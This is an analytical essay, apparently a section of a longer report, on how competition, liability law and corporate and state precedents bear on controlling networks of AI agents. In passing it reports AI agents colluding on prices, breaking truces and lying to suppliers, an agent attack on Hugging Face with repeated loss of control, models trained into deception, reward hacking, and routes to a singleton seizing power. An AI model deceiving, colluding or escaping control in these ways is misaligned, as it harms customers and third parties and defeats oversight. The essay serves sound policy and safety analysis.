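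Customers in the Arena could compare prices and nearly always chose the cheapest drink, so competition kept prices down. But they couldn't compare refund policies, and Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games. Competition among AI agents is therefore most likely to erode things that customers can't observe, or that affect people other than the customer. Safety testing often fits both descriptions, since customers can't easily check how thoroughly a developer tested an agent, and an accident may harm strangers.

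Alexander lists four things that slow the race to the bottom: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that competition often benefits consumers. Sleep is an example of a physical limit, because employers can't make people work without it, however hard they compete. Alexander worries that technology will weaken most of the four. AI agents don't need sleep, so that limit no longer protects workers whose jobs they can do.

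### Can developers overrule selection?

Animals inherit their traits from their parents, and nobody can edit a whole species at once. But AI developers can make every instance of a model alike, which leaves little variation for selection to act on, and they can replace every instance if they find a fault.

A change to the earlier example shows how much correction would be needed. Suppose that in each round, after the agents have multiplied, developers find a share m of the careless agents and make them careful. If m is less than 0.05, the ratio of careful to careless agents settles at

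m/(0.05 − m).

If developers correct 1 per cent of careless agents each round, only 20 per cent of the population will be careful in the long run. Correcting 4 per cent raises that share to 80 per cent, and at 5 per cent or more, careless agents disappear. Developers therefore have to correct careless agents about as fast as competition favours them, which doesn't require catching most of them.

The vending test results look more like a series of training decisions than a steady evolution. Among Claude models, collusion fell with Opus 4.8, rose with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Traits that change this much from one model to the next are not following a fixed course set by competition.

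But central training can also cause drift if developers train for whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models on feedback from simulated audiences. The models' sales pitches won 6.3 per cent more sales but contained 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. Their election messages won 4.9 per cent more votes but contained 22.3 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. If a developer trained its main model this way, every copy would change at once.

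Developers also compete, and one that corrects its careless agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. Selection can therefore act on companies even if it no longer acts on individual agents. Because there are only a few leading developers, they vary much less than millions of agents would and can reach an agreement more easily. But each developer's decision also affects far more agents.

### Agreements among machines

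AI agents might escape a prisoner's dilemma more easily than people do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs could cooperate even if they met only once, provided they could read each other's code. Each fish farmer could hand the decision to a program that runs the filter only if every other farm is using the same program. If all the farmers use it, they earn $700 each. A farmer who secretly switched to a different program would cause all the others to disconnect their filters, and so would earn nothing.

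Real AI agents can't yet read each other that well. Two instances with identical weights may have different instructions, and nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whether it will keep a promise. In the Arena, agents had only each other's word, which proved unreliable when Opus 5 broke 11 truces. Better ways to verify an agent's code and instructions could help agents judge whom to trust, and might cost far less than human inspectors and courts.

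Binding agreements would not always be good for people. The farmers' agreement to run filters and the vending machines' agreement to charge $2.15 would each end a competition that leaves its members worse off. But the filters harm nobody outside the agreement, while the price floor takes money from customers. If AI agents become very good at keeping promises to one another, people will benefit only from agreements that take their interests into account.

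### A singleton as the cure

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that competition could gradually replace beings who enjoy art, play and conversation with others who only work, because the workers would produce more. He argued that people could avoid this in the long run only by taking control of evolution, which would require a singleton. A country that protected leisure on its own would lose ground to countries that didn't. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could enforce an agreement on everybody.

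Alexander similarly concludes that an authoritarian state might stop the race within its own borders but probably could not compete with unconstrained foreign rivals. He places his hope in a "Gardener", a superintelligence that pursues human values and is powerful enough to keep competitors out.

A singleton would avoid this competition, but it would make its own mistakes permanent. Suppose that a competitive world starts with a value of 1 and loses 1 per cent of what remains each year. Suppose also that a singleton has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the full value forever and a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. The singleton's expected value is 0.9, and the competitive world falls below that after about 10 years. If the singleton has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping the value, the competitive world stays ahead for about 69 years.

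This favours a singleton in the long run, but only if nothing stops the drift. If people halt the decline at 0.8, for example, the singleton with a 50 per cent chance of being good never becomes the better choice. A bad singleton would also prevent anyone from returning to competition, while a competitive world can still form a singleton later, once people know more about how to make one safe, so there is a good case for waiting when drift is slow.

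A singleton also has to win before it can end competition, and the contest may be a race to the bottom. A developer that spends six months testing its system could lose to one that skips the tests. Competition would then partly determine the singleton's values, and no rivals would be left to limit the damage if those values were bad. Rivals that cooperate well enough to avoid such a race might also be able to control drift without a singleton.

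Others may also fight to prevent a singleton. NonZeroSumJames, in *The Natural Alliance of Everyone Else*, argues that individuals who want to survive will always outnumber those who need to dominate, and will rightly treat a would-be dominator as a threat. The argument applies to AI systems as well as people. But a large majority can still lose to a much stronger opponent, and the alliance faces a prisoner's dilemma, since each member would prefer the others to do the fighting. An attempt to create a singleton could therefore lead to a war, even if the singleton's goals were good.

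A singleton wouldn't have to control everything. The fish farmers need an authority only over filters, and could still compete on the quality of their fish. A singleton over many AI agents could likewise enforce just a few rules against the most harmful kinds of competition. But to enforce even one rule on superintelligent agents, it would need enough power to defeat any group of them that resisted, and it could use that power to impose other rules nobody had agreed to.

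## Who answers for what a network does

A $300 fine would keep the fish farms' filters running, but only if an inspector could tell which farm had polluted the lake and make its owner pay. In a network of AI agents, it may be hard to find anyone to fine, because hundreds of people and programs may have contributed to a harm, and each may have had a good reason for what it did.

### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

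The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in an article about government officials. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this among four barriers to accountability in computing:

- Many hands: programmers, managers, suppliers and users all contribute to what a system does.
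- Bugs: people accept faults as a normal part of software, so nobody has to answer for a particular one.
- The computer as scapegoat: an organisation blames the machine, and the questions stop there.
- Ownership without liability: companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it causes.

One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software had faults, its designers had removed safety locks used in earlier models, and the manufacturer was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Together, the people involved could have prevented the overdoses.

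In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem he called the responsibility gap. If a machine keeps learning after its release, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does. This can happen even if one firm built the machine and one person uses it.

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, just as part of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light on their panel had led them to think that an open valve was closed.

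### A school lunch

Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a caterer, which uses it to run a school lunch service. A head teacher enters the pupils' allergies, including one child's sesame allergy, and approves a menu of sandwiches made with a sesame-free sunflower spread. An orchestrating agent then assigns one sub-agent to order the ingredients and another to print allergy labels from the approved menu. To protect the pupils' privacy, it doesn't pass on their medical details.

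The wholesaler has run out of the spread. The ordering agent follows its instructions and picks a replacement that costs the same, contains no nuts and is suitable for schools. The new spread contains sesame, but the labels don't mention it, and the child has a serious reaction.

We normally blame someone for a harm only if they helped to cause it, could have foreseen it and could have prevented it.

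| Link in the chain | Helped to cause it? | Could have foreseen it? | Could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only by supplying a general-purpose model | No, it didn't know how the service worked | Hardly, since it never saw the orders |
| Caterer | Yes, it designed the service | Perhaps, though each agent had passed its tests | Yes, by adding a final check |
| Head teacher | Only by approving a safe menu | No, nobody reported the change | No, the change came later |
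| Orchestrating agent | Yes, it kept back the allergy list | No, it didn't hear about the replacement | Yes, by asking to hear about changes |
| Ordering agent | Yes, it chose the spread | No, it had no allergy list | Yes, by choosing another spread |
| Labelling agent | Yes, its labels left out sesame | No, it worked from the approved menu | Yes, by waiting for the delivery |

Most links fail the foresight condition. The three agents could have acted differently, but none had information that would have given it a reason to. Even if one of them had met all three conditions, it could not pay the family or be sued. The developer and the head teacher had little control over the order. The lunchtime assistant, who is not in the table, may be the most likely to be blamed, for handing over the sandwich without reading the jar.

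The caterer comes closest to meeting all three conditions. A court would ask whether a careful caterer would have expected a late substitution to make the labels wrong. If this has never happened before, the caterer has a fair defence, but a much weaker one the next time. Ordinary rules of blame therefore work well for failures that repeat, but less well for a network that keeps failing in new ways.

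The caterer can at least repair the service, because it owns all three agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) classify networks by how far their agents fall under a common authority. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. If the ordering agent belonged to the wholesaler, the caterer would need the wholesaler's agreement to add a check. In an open market, the caterer might not even know who ran the agent. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover.

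### How well can investigators trace a failure?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the agent and the step that made a team fail. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that had tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. They defined a decisive error by a counterfactual. For agent i acting at step t,

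Δ(i, t) = 1 if the team failed but would have succeeded had agent i acted correctly at step t, and 0 otherwise.

If a run contained several decisive errors, the earliest one counted as the cause.

Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors, or nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers and discussed those until they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o, a model from 2024, find the errors in the same records. It read each record all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly judged which half contained the error.

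| | Best method | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent | Whole record at once | 53.5% | About 21% |
| Finding the step | One step at a time | 14.2% | About 12% |

The model was therefore much better than chance at finding the agent, but barely better than chance at finding the step. In the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the step. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not consistently better. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date.

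Some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect model. The definition assumes that somebody made a mistake, but in the school lunch case each agent had good reason to act as it did. If we count any action that would have saved the child as the correct one, there are at least three decisive errors, and choosing the earliest puts the blame on the orchestrating agent for protecting the pupils' privacy. It might be sensible to repair the service at that step, but blaming the agent is a poor account of who was at fault. The definition also assumes that agents take turns, but in many real networks thousands of agents act at once.

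The methods did better on patterns than on single cases. In one system with many recorded failures, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most. A developer can use such a pattern to decide what to repair, but a court has to decide who caused a particular injury.

Investigators can learn much more when they have good records. Wijk and colleagues could identify the agent that found the way into Hugging Face, but they had nearly complete transcripts, all from one company. In an open market, the records would belong to many companies, each with a reason to withhold anything that might incriminate it.

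Finding the agent also helped very little, because it was one of many copies of the same model and deleting it would have left the others unchanged. Only OpenAI could retrain the model or change the tests.

### What liability does to incentives

A network stays aligned only if somebody repairs it when it goes wrong, and people are more likely to repair it if they pay for its failures. Suppose the caterer can spend £2,000 a year on a final allergy check that would prevent a £500,000 injury. Without the check, the injury has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Its expected cost is 0.01 × £500,000 = £5,000 a year, so the check is well worth its price. Whether the caterer has a financial reason to buy it depends on who pays for the injury.

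| Rule | Caterer's expected yearly cost without the check | Worth buying the check? |
|---|---|---|
| The family must prove fault, and succeeds a quarter of the time | £1,250 | No |
| Five firms in the chain split the damages equally | £1,000 | No |
| The caterer pays in full, whether or not it was at fault | £5,000 | Yes |
| The caterer must pay in full but has only £60,000 | £600 | No |

Five firms that split the damages could each pay £400 for the check and all be better off. But they would have to know about one another and agree to do it, which is least likely in an open market.

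Making the caterer pay regardless of fault is called strict liability. The family doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the network, and the caterer has a reason to look for failures that nobody has foreseen. The main objection is that some of these failures will be impossible to prevent at a reasonable cost, so the rule may drive useful services out of business. It also matters who has to pay, because a developer that was strictly liable for everything its customers did with a model might refuse to sell it to schools.

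Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a start-up whose founder leaves the work to a team of unsupervised AI agents. One agent copies data from websites, perhaps against their terms. Another looks for product ideas in patent databases, and a third writes glowing financial forecasts for investors. Some of this could be a civil or criminal wrong if a person did it. But as Kolt points out, the agents are not legal persons, and it is hard to hold the founder vicariously liable for what they do. Vicarious liability normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and the law doesn't treat an AI agent as capable of committing one. Fraud is especially hard to establish, because it usually requires someone who knew that the forecast was false or didn't care whether it was true.

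Legislators can write rules that avoid this problem. Kolt notes that laws on advanced AI in California and New York already refer to actions by a model that would be crimes, such as theft or extortion, if a human committed them.

Both kinds of liability require the family to find out whose agent ordered the spread. Giving every agent an identity tied to a legal owner would help, and a market could make this a condition of entry. However, an identity shows who owns an agent, not who was at fault. The owner may also be a company with no money.

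Compulsory insurance would help with the last problem. If the insurer can see whether the caterer has a final check, it can charge about £5,000 a year more when there isn't one, so the caterer will buy the check. Otherwise, the premium will be the same with or without the check, and the caterer will have no reason to be careful.

Correlated failure is a harder problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 caterers. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing £50 million in total. Now suppose all the caterers use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a shared fault injures a child at every one of them. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe £5 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

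### Making the collective pay

If nobody in a network deserves the blame, the law could hold the network itself liable. List told Franklin and Rachman that the law already treats companies this way. A company can be liable even if no employee, manager or director is, and in some countries that includes criminal liability. List suggests that without a rule like this, nobody might answer for harm from AI, just as nobody answers for an avalanche.

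List also asks how anyone would punish an AI collective. A court can take a company's assets, but a team of agents may have none. An open market usually isn't a group agent by List's standard, so there may be nothing to sue apart from its members. One solution is for every agent's owner to pay into a common fund, so that victims get paid without proving who was at fault. The United States does something like this for nuclear power, where all reactor operators have to contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than that reactor's own insurance covers. But if 1,000 owners share the costs equally, an owner whose carelessness adds £5,000 pays only £5 of that, which weakens its incentive to be careful.

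Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would create a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could run, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company could sign contracts and hold property in its own name, and it would not need human shareholders. Even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the obligations it had when it was set up. That liability might not cover an injury a year later.

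The government's deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. By 19 August the government had backed down, and AI-run firms would now have to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). In September, experts in Pessarini (2026), *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, still called the plan a laboratory of "artificial impunity". A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Responsabilidad Civil por Daños de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, would set civil liability rules for harm from AI systems, with the aim of guaranteeing compensation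 for victims.

Legally requiring a named responsible person gives victims someone to sue, but it could create a moral crumple zone. A firm could pay someone with few assets and no understanding of its agents to sign the forms. That person would not meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires someone who understands what the system can do. The rule would work better if the responsible person also had the power to stop the agents and insurance to cover the harm.

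Fines may also fail to deter a company without shareholders. They influence ordinary companies because the owners lose money and can replace the managers. If nobody owns the company, a fine can compensate a victim, but it will deter the company only if its agents act to protect its money.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta argues that they broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares.

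Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that "rogue" AI was to blame. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could be destructive, but still tested them without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment and with too little oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

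OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Similar problems at other companies would not excuse OpenAI if it had been careless, and they could even count against it, since a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

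The suit offers a way around Matthias's responsibility gap. OpenAI may have been unable to predict what any particular agent would do, but Bonta argues that it knew enough about the danger to take more care. We blame someone who releases a tiger in a park even though they can't predict whom it will bite. Suing the company also avoids the problem of many hands, because Bonta doesn't have to choose among the staff who misjudged the June alert, the people who designed the tests and the managers who restarted them.

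Florida has gone further in a separate suit over ChatGPT's effects on the public. According to PPC Land (2026), the state filed negligence and strict liability claims in June against five OpenAI companies and also named the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

If California wins, the effect on OpenAI will depend largely on how the court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If each of a million misled users counted the same way, it would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes in its practices, which would do more to correct the problem than a small fine.

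The case is relatively easy in one respect, because a single company ran all the agents. If the 700 attackers had belonged to 700 owners, each owner could have argued that the attack would have gone ahead without its agent, and they might all have been right. The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway, so every member of a group that caused harm together can be excused under it.

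### Would a single agent leave a smaller gap?

A single agent running the school lunches would have had the allergy list when it chose the spread, and would have known about the new spread when it printed the labels. If something still went wrong, there would be one record to search. But the developer, the caterer and the head teacher would all still be involved, and the developer might employ thousands of people. Replacing several agents with one reduces the number of parties who contribute to an outcome, but often doesn't remove the people with money and legal duties.

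Matthias's gap could also be wider for a single superintelligent agent than for a network. People can often understand a specialist that only orders food, even if they can't predict the whole network. A superintelligent agent would find plans that its developer could not have thought of, so the developer could more easily say that it could not have foreseen the harm. Bonta's argument would answer this if the developer had known that the agent was dangerous and released it anyway. The argument is harder to apply to an open market, because nobody decides to release one. A market grows as thousands of owners each add an agent that may be harmless on its own.

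Accountability depends more on the number of owners than on the number of agents. Responsibility can be easier to assign for a swarm owned by one company than for a single agent whose developer, operator and users all blame one another.

Knowing who is responsible is useful only if someone can hold them to account. If one company controlled a superintelligent agent powerful enough to defy courts and governments, nobody could make the company pay a fine, even though everyone would know it was responsible. The owners of a network would be harder to identify, but a court could more easily force any one of them to pay.

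## Corporations and states as precedents

Some corporations and states are very powerful artificial agents, and courts can already make them pay fines or damages. A company such as Boeing can design an airliner that no single engineer could, and a state can run a pension system for a hundred million people. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporations are artificial creatures that already act as intelligent agents in our society. Neither corporations nor states are superintelligent, but people have tried to control both for centuries, longer than they have tried to control any other artificial agents.

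Under corporate personhood, the law treats a company as a person for some purposes. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it can outlive its founders. Its shareholders usually have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's debts. List told Franklin and Rachman that the limited liability company was one of the big innovations in economic history, though it also had downsides. People harmed by a company can sue it instead of thousands of shareholders, but they may get nothing if it has run out of money.

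### Paying for what can be measured

Principal-agent theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can get another, the agent, to serve the principal's goals. The agent usually knows things that the principal doesn't. A builder may be less skilled than the customer thinks (adverse selection), or may do shoddy work inside a wall, where the customer can't see it (moral hazard). *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has suggested that the principal-agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy. Shareholders who delegate to managers, and voters who delegate to ministers, can't watch everything their agents do.

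Paying for results is an obvious remedy, but it can backfire when only some results are measurable. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using teachers as one example. Suppose a teacher likes the job enough to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary, and will divide the time as the school asks. The teacher spends x hours on basic skills, which tests measure, and y hours on curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't. Pupils need both, so the value of their education is x × y. Working h hours, when h is above 40, costs the teacher (h − 40)²/2 pounds in tiredness, so one more hour costs about h − 40 pounds.

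The school then offers a bonus of £10 for each hour's worth of improvement in test scores. The teacher works until another hour would cost £10, which happens at 50 hours. The teacher spends all 50 on basic skills, because the other work is just as tiring and earns nothing.

| Arrangement | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher, fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
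| One teacher, £10 bonus | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two half-time teachers, bonus for one | 30 | 20 | 600 |

Even a £1 bonus for test scores would lead the teacher to stop spending time on curiosity, yet anyone who looked only at the scores would think the bonus a great success. It would take a larger bonus to have this effect on a teacher who cared about curiosity, but Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in a model of this kind a fixed wage is better than any bonus.

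Another of their remedies, shown in the last row of the table, is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Each half-time teacher willingly works 20 hours, and the school pays a bonus only to the one who teaches basic skills. A network of specialised AI agents could use this remedy more easily than a single general agent. But the tasks must be separable, and in Shen and colleagues' AI consultancies, the agents with narrow jobs were the ones that overlooked the client's victims.

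### Five ways to control a company

People have five main ways to control a company, and each relies on something outside it:

- Charter: the document that creates a company can limit what it may do, if a state is strong enough to enforce the limits. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, came to have an army of about 260,000. Parliament ended its rule over India only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.
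- Board: directors can question and dismiss the managers on the owners' behalf, but they get much of their information from those managers.
- Liability: courts can make a company pay for harm if victims can find evidence and the company has money.
- Antitrust: a government can block mergers, punish price-fixing and break up a monopoly. It has to be more powerful than the company, and customers need rivals to turn to.
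- Dissolution: a court can close a company altogether, which is practical only if people can manage without it.

Antitrust succeeded against AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system and had about a million employees. The government sued in 1974. In 1982 the company agreed to give up its local networks, and seven regional companies took them over on 1 January 1984. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90 per cent to about 55 per cent in ten years. The government did not have to use force, but the break-up came more than nine years after the suit.

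Wells Fargo's failure closely resembles the case of the teacher's bonus. From 1998 the bank pushed its branch staff to sell more and more products to existing customers. It could easily count sales, but it was harder to tell whether a customer needed the product. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* describes how thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent, sometimes by forging signatures. Senior managers of the branch division knew about such practices by 2002, and an internal investigator called them a "growing plague" in 2004, but the practices continued until 2016. The division's leaders played the problem down to the board by blaming individual staff instead of the sales targets.

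In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion, having already made significant changes to its management and board. A federal prosecutor said this went far beyond "the cost of doing business", but the payment equalled about eight weeks' profit at the bank's 2019 rate and came 18 years after senior managers learned of the fraud.

### Ambition against ambition

People can control a state through elections, separated powers, courts and, if all else fails, revolt. Elections require an honest count and losers who leave office. Judges have no army, so courts depend on officials to obey their rulings. A revolt needs many people and, usually, soldiers who won't fire on them.

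Separated powers depend on officials who want to keep their own authority. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison argued that each branch of government should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the members of the others. They would then resist encroachment out of self-interest, so he didn't have to assume they would be good. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to divide it into two houses, elected in different ways. He also thought that a large country would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority would seldom form.

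Drexler's proposal to stop AI systems from colluding resembles Madison's separation of powers in several ways, including that members have opposed objectives and few channels between them. But copies of one model wouldn't have separate wills just because one copy wrote the rules and another enforced them. Madison also called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions" and considered the government's dependence on the people to be the primary control. AI agents that checked one another but didn't depend on people would lack that primary control.

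South Korea's National Assembly can vote to end martial law, a safeguard that has both succeeded and failed. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly. Lawmakers forced their way in, and at about 1 a.m. 190 of them voted unanimously to end it (Egypt Independent). Yoon gave way about three hours later. The Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85 (The Independent, *A look at major events that led to ex-South Korean president's conviction*). Removing him required six votes on the Constitutional Court, and all eight sitting justices voted for removal 111 days after the case began (Hong, 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*).

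The criminal courts then convicted Yoon. By July 2026 he had a final seven-year sentence and was appealing a life sentence for rebellion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December an appeal court sentenced him to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*).

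In May 1952, by contrast, President Syngman Rhee declared martial law in Busan, the wartime capital, and military police detained dozens of Assembly members. The Assembly voted to end martial law, but Rhee ignored the vote. The army's chief of staff refused to send combat troops, so Rhee relied on military police under another general. In July, with police around the building, the Assembly voted 163 to 0 for the change Rhee wanted in how presidents were elected. He stayed in power until 1960, when more than 180 people died in an uprising over a rigged election and soldiers declined to fire on the crowds.

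*Testing Democratic Resilience* (Won, 2025) attributes the difference between 1952 and 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded. In 2024, many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. Newsday reports, however, that the Constitutional Court later removed the national police chief for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful.

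### The need for people

Much of people's control over firms and states comes from inside them. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or leave. Staff at Wells Fargo told the *Los Angeles Times* about the sales pressure in 2013, and the city sued the bank in 2015. Thousands of their colleagues had gone along with the fraud for years, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee that people will. But it does mean that a chief executive or a president has to persuade, pay or frighten many people before anything happens.

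Automation could remove the human checks on a company while leaving the formal controls in place. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers what might happen if companies became automated, and compares the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to conquer territory that contains more resources. An automated company could still have a charter and pay fines, but it would have no employees who could alert a journalist and no managers who could be deterred by the threat of prison.

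Oil-rich states offer some evidence of what happens when a government needs its people less. Suppose two governments each spend 100. One raises 80 from taxes, while the other raises 10 from taxes and the rest from oil. If half of all taxpayers refuse to pay, the first government loses 40 and has to negotiate, while the second loses only 5. An oil-rich government can also afford to buy support and hire more police.

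Researchers have produced hundreds of studies since 2001 on the resource curse, the claim that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's government. The political scientist Michael Ross found robust evidence in *What have we learned about the resource curse?* (2014) that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some types of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

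The explanation is much less certain. Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2018) says that most published studies are consistent with a curse but researchers disagree considerably about how it works. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that the curse disappears when researchers follow each country over a long period instead of comparing oil states with others. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that an effect did emerge after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, oil does the most harm when the revenue goes directly to the rulers. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

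Oil is an imperfect guide to AI because it mainly replaces taxpayers, while AI could also replace soldiers and officials. AI's effect might therefore be much larger than any found in these studies. Norway's experience gives some reason to strengthen democratic institutions before AI revenue arrives, although one country can't show that this would be enough.

### Why a superintelligence might not resemble a company

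Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that the comparison with corporations is misleading, because they do much better than individuals only on work that divides easily among many people. In 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have hired the best available Go player, but its team probably wouldn't have played much better than that person. A company also can't think faster than its employees or make perfectly cooperative copies of them. It faces other companies, governments and a public with comparable abilities, and its managers may go to prison if they break the law.

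Most importantly, a company's staff are human. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everyone into them. He points out that even tobacco companies employ people who might object to that.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, adds that choosing the best of many people's ideas has diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best idea will score about 131 on average in a group of ten, 150 in a group of 100 and 165 in a group of 1,000. Even these scores assume that people think independently and that the managers can recognise the best idea. A superintelligence could come up with plans that no person would have thought of or recognised as good.

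Miles also distinguishes how much work a system does from how quickly it reacts. A large company does a lot of work but reacts slowly, which gives governments time to respond. The fraud at Wells Fargo continued for 14 years after senior managers learned of it. An AI network working 100 times as fast would do the same amount in about 51 days, but a court case would still take years unless the courts sped up too.

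Most of these differences apply to a distributed superintelligence as well as to a single agent. A swarm of AI agents can copy its members and work at machine speed, and it may have no member who would object to a terrible plan. The exception is the presence of rivals, since a network of agents with different owners would have members of comparable strength, as an economy does, whereas a singleton would have no equals to restrain it.

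Governments may also be a large part of why companies behave well. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* observes that governments wouldn't let large companies keep nuclear arsenals, although some companies might want them. It argues that we should therefore count the record of governments too. That record is much worse, since wars between states killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. Unlike companies, the strongest states have no far more powerful authority above them, and a superintelligence might be in the same position.

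### Filling the gaps in a contract

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield defend a more limited use of the analogy in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A complete contract would specify an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, describe it all clearly or always prove to a court what happened. They argue that developers can't write a complete reward function for an AI system either, for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat race, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

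Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks it over, since its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker whose contract covered only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that a court, an employer or a neighbour would treat being careful as part of the job, and would probably feel guilty about breaking the vase. If the boxes held urgent medical supplies, the same worker might sensibly knock the vase over.

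People can manage with incomplete contracts because laws, customs and consciences fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that external penalties, such as damages or a lost reputation, seem difficult to transfer to AI. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would consider wrong and count that against those actions when deciding what to do. This differs from learning one user's preferences because a community's rules come from many people's interactions. In the generator auction, this ability might have led the bidders to consider the other hospital's patients.

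The proposal relies on the community's standards remaining human. Kolt points out that advanced agents may help write, interpret and enforce the law, including the rules that govern them. An agent that looked to the law to fill a gap might then find an answer that other agents had supplied.

### How far the record supports a network

The lesson about incomplete contracts applies to both a single superintelligent agent and a network, because either would need some way to fill the gaps in its instructions. The record of separated powers and antitrust favors a network, but only if its members have different interests and some authority can enforce the rules among them.

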